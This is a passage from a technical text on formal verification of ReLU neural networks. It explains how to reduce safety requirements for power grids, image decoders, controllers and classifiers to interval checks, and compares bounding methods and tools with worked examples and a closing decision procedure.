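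An optimisation model would normally represent the imbalances and overloads as extra variables. Because each variable is penalised, its optimal value equals the size of the violation, for example max(|flow| − limit, 0). Tekeler and colleagues therefore replaced the variables with these formulas. The resulting computation is untrained but uses the same operations as a ReLU network, so IBP can bound its output.

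They compared the IBP bound with the true optimum from Gurobi on grids of up to 617 buses, the nodes where generators and consumers connect. The average gap was below 3.98% for every grid size, but the largest gap, on a 617-bus grid, was 22.56%. At that size, IBP was on average about 15,000 times as fast as Gurobi, which produced a solution rather than only a bound.

IBP bounds each term of the total separately, so its upper bound can combine the highest consumer value with the lowest generating cost even if no single set of choices achieves both. The small average gaps suggest that this has little effect on the bound in most of the solved cases.

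Beyond 617 buses, Gurobi ran out of memory when the problem included every line failure, so nobody knows how tight the bounds are there. IBP still computed bounds for a grid of 8,316 buses with 6,289 possible line failures in an average of 23.8 seconds per time period. Even a loose upper bound is conclusive if it is negative, because every permitted choice then gives a negative total and the operator can reject the case without solving it. For the 2,000-bus and 6,717-bus grids, the upper bound was negative in all 25 test cases for at least one time period.

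In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) applied an exact reduction to a trained network that reconstructs images from noisy radio signals. Their requirement was a limit on the mean absolute error over the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so writing this limit as separate linear inequalities would take 2³⁰⁷² of them. With the two-ReLU formula for absolute values, the verifier only has to compare one average with one threshold.

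In tests with real radio hardware, the worst observed error was 0.082 and the certified bound was 0.128. If those transmissions stayed within the assumed noise range, the bound was at most 56% above the true worst case. Such a tight bound depended on training that penalised sensitivity to noise, which reduced the largest network's certified bound from above 1 to 0.08.

The reduction is exact for mean absolute error, but engineers usually judge these systems by a measure based on mean squared error. Le and colleagues chose absolute error because their verification method could not represent squares. Replacing one requirement with another can matter more than how loose the bounds are.

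### The next state of a controlled system

The safety requirement for a controller with output u = f(x) usually concerns the next state, Ax + Bu, which combines the outputs with one another and with the current state x. Bounding u alone ignores how u depends on x.

Kotha and colleagues use a simple system of this kind. The state consists of a position p and a velocity v, and at each step

- the next position is p + v + 0.5u
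- the next velocity is v + u

Suppose the controller computes z = −0.5p − v and outputs u, which is z limited to [−1, 1]. Two ReLUs are enough to compute u, since u = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1. If p starts in [−1, 1] and v in [−0.5, 0.5], then z always lies in [−1, 1], so u equals z.

The exact range of u is [−1, 1]. Adding the separate ranges of p, v and u allows a next position of up to 2 in either direction and a next velocity of up to 1.5. But the controller pushes against the motion. Substituting its formula gives

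- next position = 0.75p + 0.5v, which lies in [−1, 1]
- next velocity = −0.5p, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]

A box is forward invariant if, from every state inside it, the next state is also inside it. Verifying this for a single step proves that a system starting in the box never leaves it.

To get this result from a verifier, the engineer makes the next state the network's output. The network must carry x past the hidden layers, through extra neurons or a direct connection from input to output, so that the final layer can apply A and B.

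The choice of bounding method still matters because IBP again gives the loose limits of 2 and 1.5, while linear bound propagation and zonotopes give the exact ranges.

Le and colleagues found a similar benefit at the input of their image decoder. An error in the receiver's estimate of the radio channel rotates every received symbol by the same unknown angle. If the verifier gives each symbol its own interval, the intervals also include cases where the symbols rotate by different angles. Le and colleagues added a layer that computes all the rotated symbols from the two coordinates of one shared rotation. For their largest network, this lowered the median certified bound from 0.46 to 0.27.

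For two-level lattice networks, the general algorithm for polytopes can check forward invariance if each linear program gets a different objective. Ferlez and Shoukry tried this on randomly generated controllers and systems in their paper on verification complexity. These checks generally ran faster than their checks of a single output limit. However, none of the random sets was invariant, so the tool could usually stop at an early counterexample, and the experiment does not show how long proving invariance takes.

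### Error over repeated steps

If a requirement covers many steps, a verifier can compute a box around the next states, use that box as the new set of starting states, and repeat. This brings back the wrapping effect, now between time steps instead of layers.

The table shows the largest possible |p| and |v| for the example system. The middle column comes from exact bounds on each next state, with a new box at every step. The last column comes from bounding the control separately.

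| Step | True limits | New box from exact next-state bounds | New box from separate control bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 2 and 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 4 and 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.13 and 0.25 | 1 and 0.5 | 7 and 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.05 and 0.06 | 1 and 0.5 | 11 and 4.5 |

The true states quickly approach zero, but the boxes in the middle column never shrink. They are enough to prove that the system stays safe inside the starting box forever, but not that it comes close to zero, even though every bound is exact.

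One remedy is to treat the state after several steps as the output, which requires a network containing one copy of the controller per step. With three copies, linear bound propagation gives the true limits for the third step in this example. But the network grows with the number of steps, and in a larger system the approximations at the ReLUs would accumulate instead.

The other remedy is to split the starting set. Dividing the ranges of p and v into ten parts each gives 100 small boxes. Tracking each box separately gives a bound of 0.21 on the position after three steps, compared with 1 for a single box and a true limit of 0.13. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that a fine enough division can achieve any desired accuracy.

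Their reachability tool, L-TLLBox, uses splitting within each step as well. It encloses the current states in a cube and then works as follows:

1. Bound the controller's output over the part of the state set inside the cube, using Fast BATLLNN. A binary search finds each limit.
2. If the resulting interval for every control is narrow enough, add the bounds on Bu to the bounds on Ax and include the result in the next box.
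3. Otherwise, halve every side of the cube, which gives 2ⁿ smaller cubes for n state variables, and repeat the procedure on each.

The second step adds separate bounds, the operation that failed in the example. It loses little here because the loss cannot exceed the width of the narrower term, and the tool has already made the control interval narrow. The approach works especially well when a controller switches rapidly between steep affine functions but its output stays within a small range. The tool can then accept a large cube without examining every affine piece inside it.

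Ferlez and Shoukry compared L-TLLBox with NNV, a general reachability tool, on 40 lattice controllers with two state variables and one control. Each problem covered three steps and had a limit of four days on one processor core. L-TLLBox finished all 40. NNV finished the ten smallest and one of the next size, and on those eleven L-TLLBox was 32 to 5,392 times as fast. Its final boxes had 0.08 to 1.42 times the area of NNV's, so in some cases its bounds were looser.

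As in the Fast BATLLNN experiments, the general tool required the lattices to be converted to fully connected form. The comparison still shows that separate bounds can be useful for a requirement that mixes state and control, if the tool splits the states finely enough.

### Boxes inside curved or slanted sets

Some permitted sets have curved boundaries. For example, a robot's predicted position error may have to stay within a ball of radius r,

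y₁² + … + yₘ² ≤ r².

If a requirement confines the outputs to a ball, keeping them inside a box within that ball is enough to satisfy it, but the box excludes many permitted outputs. For m outputs and a ball of radius r, the largest such box is a cube that keeps each output within r/√m of the center. The cube's share of the ball's volume falls quickly as m grows.

| Outputs | Limit on each output, for r = 1 | Share of the ball inside the cube |
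|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 64% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.4% |

With ten outputs, a network fails the cube test if one output reaches 0.4 while the others stay at zero, although that point is far from the edge of the ball.

An inner box can lose just as much of a slanted set in two dimensions. Suppose that two outputs, y₁ and y₂, each range over [0, 10] and must stay within 1 of each other. The permitted strip has area 19, but the largest box inside it has area 1, or about 5% of the strip. Making y₁ − y₂ an output easily avoids this loss, because the requirement is then exactly that this output lies in [−1, 1]. An inner box makes sense for a slanted set only if the available tool cannot change the outputs.

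For curved sets, the engineer can often have the verifier compute bounds on each output and then check whether the resulting box fits inside the permitted set, instead of fixing a box in advance. A box fits inside a ball around the origin if its farthest corner does. Suppose the ball has radius r = 1 and the computed bounds are [−0.9, 0.9] and [−0.3, 0.3]. The first output's bounds exceed the cube's limit of 0.71, but the farthest corner is only about 0.95 from the origin, so the requirement holds.

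Another option is to replace the curved set with a polytope inside it. A regular octagon covers 90% of a disc, compared with 64% for the square, and its limits reduce exactly to interval checks on four new outputs. Polytopes are less attractive when there are many outputs, because closely approximating a curved surface can take a very large number of flat sides.

The largest inner box is not always the best choice. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in the space of network weights. The goal is a region in which every model still meets a performance requirement, so that later training cannot undo earlier learning. Computing the largest such region exactly is intractable, so the paper searches for large boxes and zonotopes that a verifier can certify. A proposed update outside a certified box is easy to correct by moving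 each weight to the nearest permitted value.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that a region can be large mainly in directions that do not help with the next task, so they steer the search towards useful directions and sometimes compute several regions. Similarly, if one output varies much more than the others, a long, narrow box may contain the reachable set when a cube with more volume does not.

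### Covering a permitted set with several boxes

Several boxes can cover more of a permitted set than one box can. Ferlez and colleagues suggest using box checks adaptively in this way when a single box is inadequate. Each output needs to lie in only one of the boxes, and different inputs may have outputs in different boxes. To use interval checks, the verifier therefore has to divide the input set and match each piece to one box that contains all of its outputs.

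Take the small network from the earlier sections, with x in [−1, 1], and suppose that these two boxes cover its permitted outputs:

- 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 1.2 and 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 1
- 1 ≤ y₁ ≤ 2 and 0.4 ≤ y₂ ≤ 1

Neither box contains the whole V. But for x up to 0.6, every output lies in the first box, and for x from 0.5 up, every output lies in the second. Splitting the input range anywhere between 0.5 and 0.6 therefore allows two sets of interval checks to prove the requirement.

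The boxes need to overlap for this to work reliably. If the first ended at y₁ = 1.1 and the second began there, the cut would have to fall exactly at x = 0.55. A verifier that repeatedly halves the range [−1, 1] never cuts exactly there, so one piece would always have outputs on both sides of the border, and neither box would contain them all.

A grid can also need too many boxes. With ten intervals per output, two outputs require 100 boxes and ten outputs require ten billion. It is usually more practical to split the inputs, compute an output box for each piece, and test that box directly against the permitted set. The verifier then creates boxes only where the network's outputs lie.

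### Requirements that separate bounds cannot decide

Separate bounds on the original outputs are generally not enough to check a requirement that contains an "or" or compares two runs. Adding a maximum (for an "or") or a second copy of the network (for two runs) produces a quantity that can be checked against an interval instead.

Kotha and colleagues discuss a classifier with scores y₀ and y₁ for two known classes and a third score, y₂, for unfamiliar inputs. If every input in a set is unfamiliar, y₂ should always be the highest score. This requirement reduces exactly to two interval checks, that y₂ − y₀ and y₂ − y₁ are both positive over the set.

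For a set of familiar inputs, the requirement is reversed. At least one of the two class scores must be as high as the third, or

max(y₀, y₁) ≥ y₂.

Both requirements use the same three scores, but only the second contains an "or". The engineer can add a layer that computes max(y₀, y₁) − y₂ and require the new output to be at least zero.

Avoiding a region has the same structure. In another of Kotha and colleagues' examples, the controlled system must avoid states with a position between 4.5 and 5.0 and a velocity between −0.25 and 0.25. To reduce this to an interval check, the engineer must make the next state the output, then add a maximum to test whether at least one coordinate lies outside its forbidden interval.

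A third type of requirement compares two runs of the same network. A lender might require that a small change in an applicant's income never change the score by much. Bounds on a single run do not show how much two nearby runs differ. In the small network, y₁ ranges over [0, 2], which proves only that its values in two runs differ by at most 2. But the slope of y₁ is never steeper than 2, so inputs that differ by at most 0.1 give values that differ by at most 0.2.

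A paired network can express this requirement. It takes x and a change d as inputs, runs one copy of the original network on x and another on x + d, and outputs the difference. The requirement then limits one output, and the input set is still a box. The rewriting is exact, but it doubles the size of the network. IBP gives a bound of about 3 on the difference because it does not track how the two copies are related. A tighter bound requires a method that tracks x through both copies.

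A limit on the steepest slope avoids the second copy. Le and colleagues computed such a limit for their decoder by finding the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, then multiplying these factors together. Their training method reduced the limit for the largest decoder from 215.6 to 25.5. This calculation is quick but can greatly overestimate the true steepest slope, because the layers may not all stretch the same change by their largest factors.

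Ferlez and Shoukry show that a bound on a lattice network's steepest slope can be read directly from its weights, which list every affine function the network can use. If every listed function is active somewhere, the bound is exact over all inputs. For y₁ = max(2x, −x), the slopes are 2 and −1, so the outputs of two runs can differ by at most twice the difference between their inputs. By contrast, computing the steepest slope exactly for a general ReLU network is NP-hard.

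### A decision procedure

An engineer with a new requirement can work through these steps:

1. **Identify the limited quantity.** If every limit applies to one network output and stays constant over the input set, check the output intervals directly.
2. **Change the outputs if the limits are linear.** Merge weighted sums of outputs into the last layer. If a limit also involves the input, as it does for the next state of a controlled system, carry the input through the network.
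3. **Look for an "or".** If the outputs must satisfy at least one of several conditions or stay outside a region, add a maximum. If the requirement compares two runs, use a paired network or a bound on the slope.
4. **Treat curved sets last.** Use an exact formula if the verifier supports one. Otherwise, test whether the computed output box fits inside the permitted set, then try a polytope with more sides. Fix an inner box in advance only if the tool requires it.
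5. **For repeated steps, look for an invariant set first.** If no suitable set is available, follow small pieces of the starting set or make a later state the output.
6. **Match the bounding method to the quantity.** IBP is a reasonable first attempt when the terms share few inputs or hidden neurons. If they rise and fall together, use a method that records how they depend on the input.
7. **Test failures against the original requirement.** An output outside an inner box may still be permitted. Search for an input that violates the original requirement, and if none turns up, tighten the bounds or split the input set.
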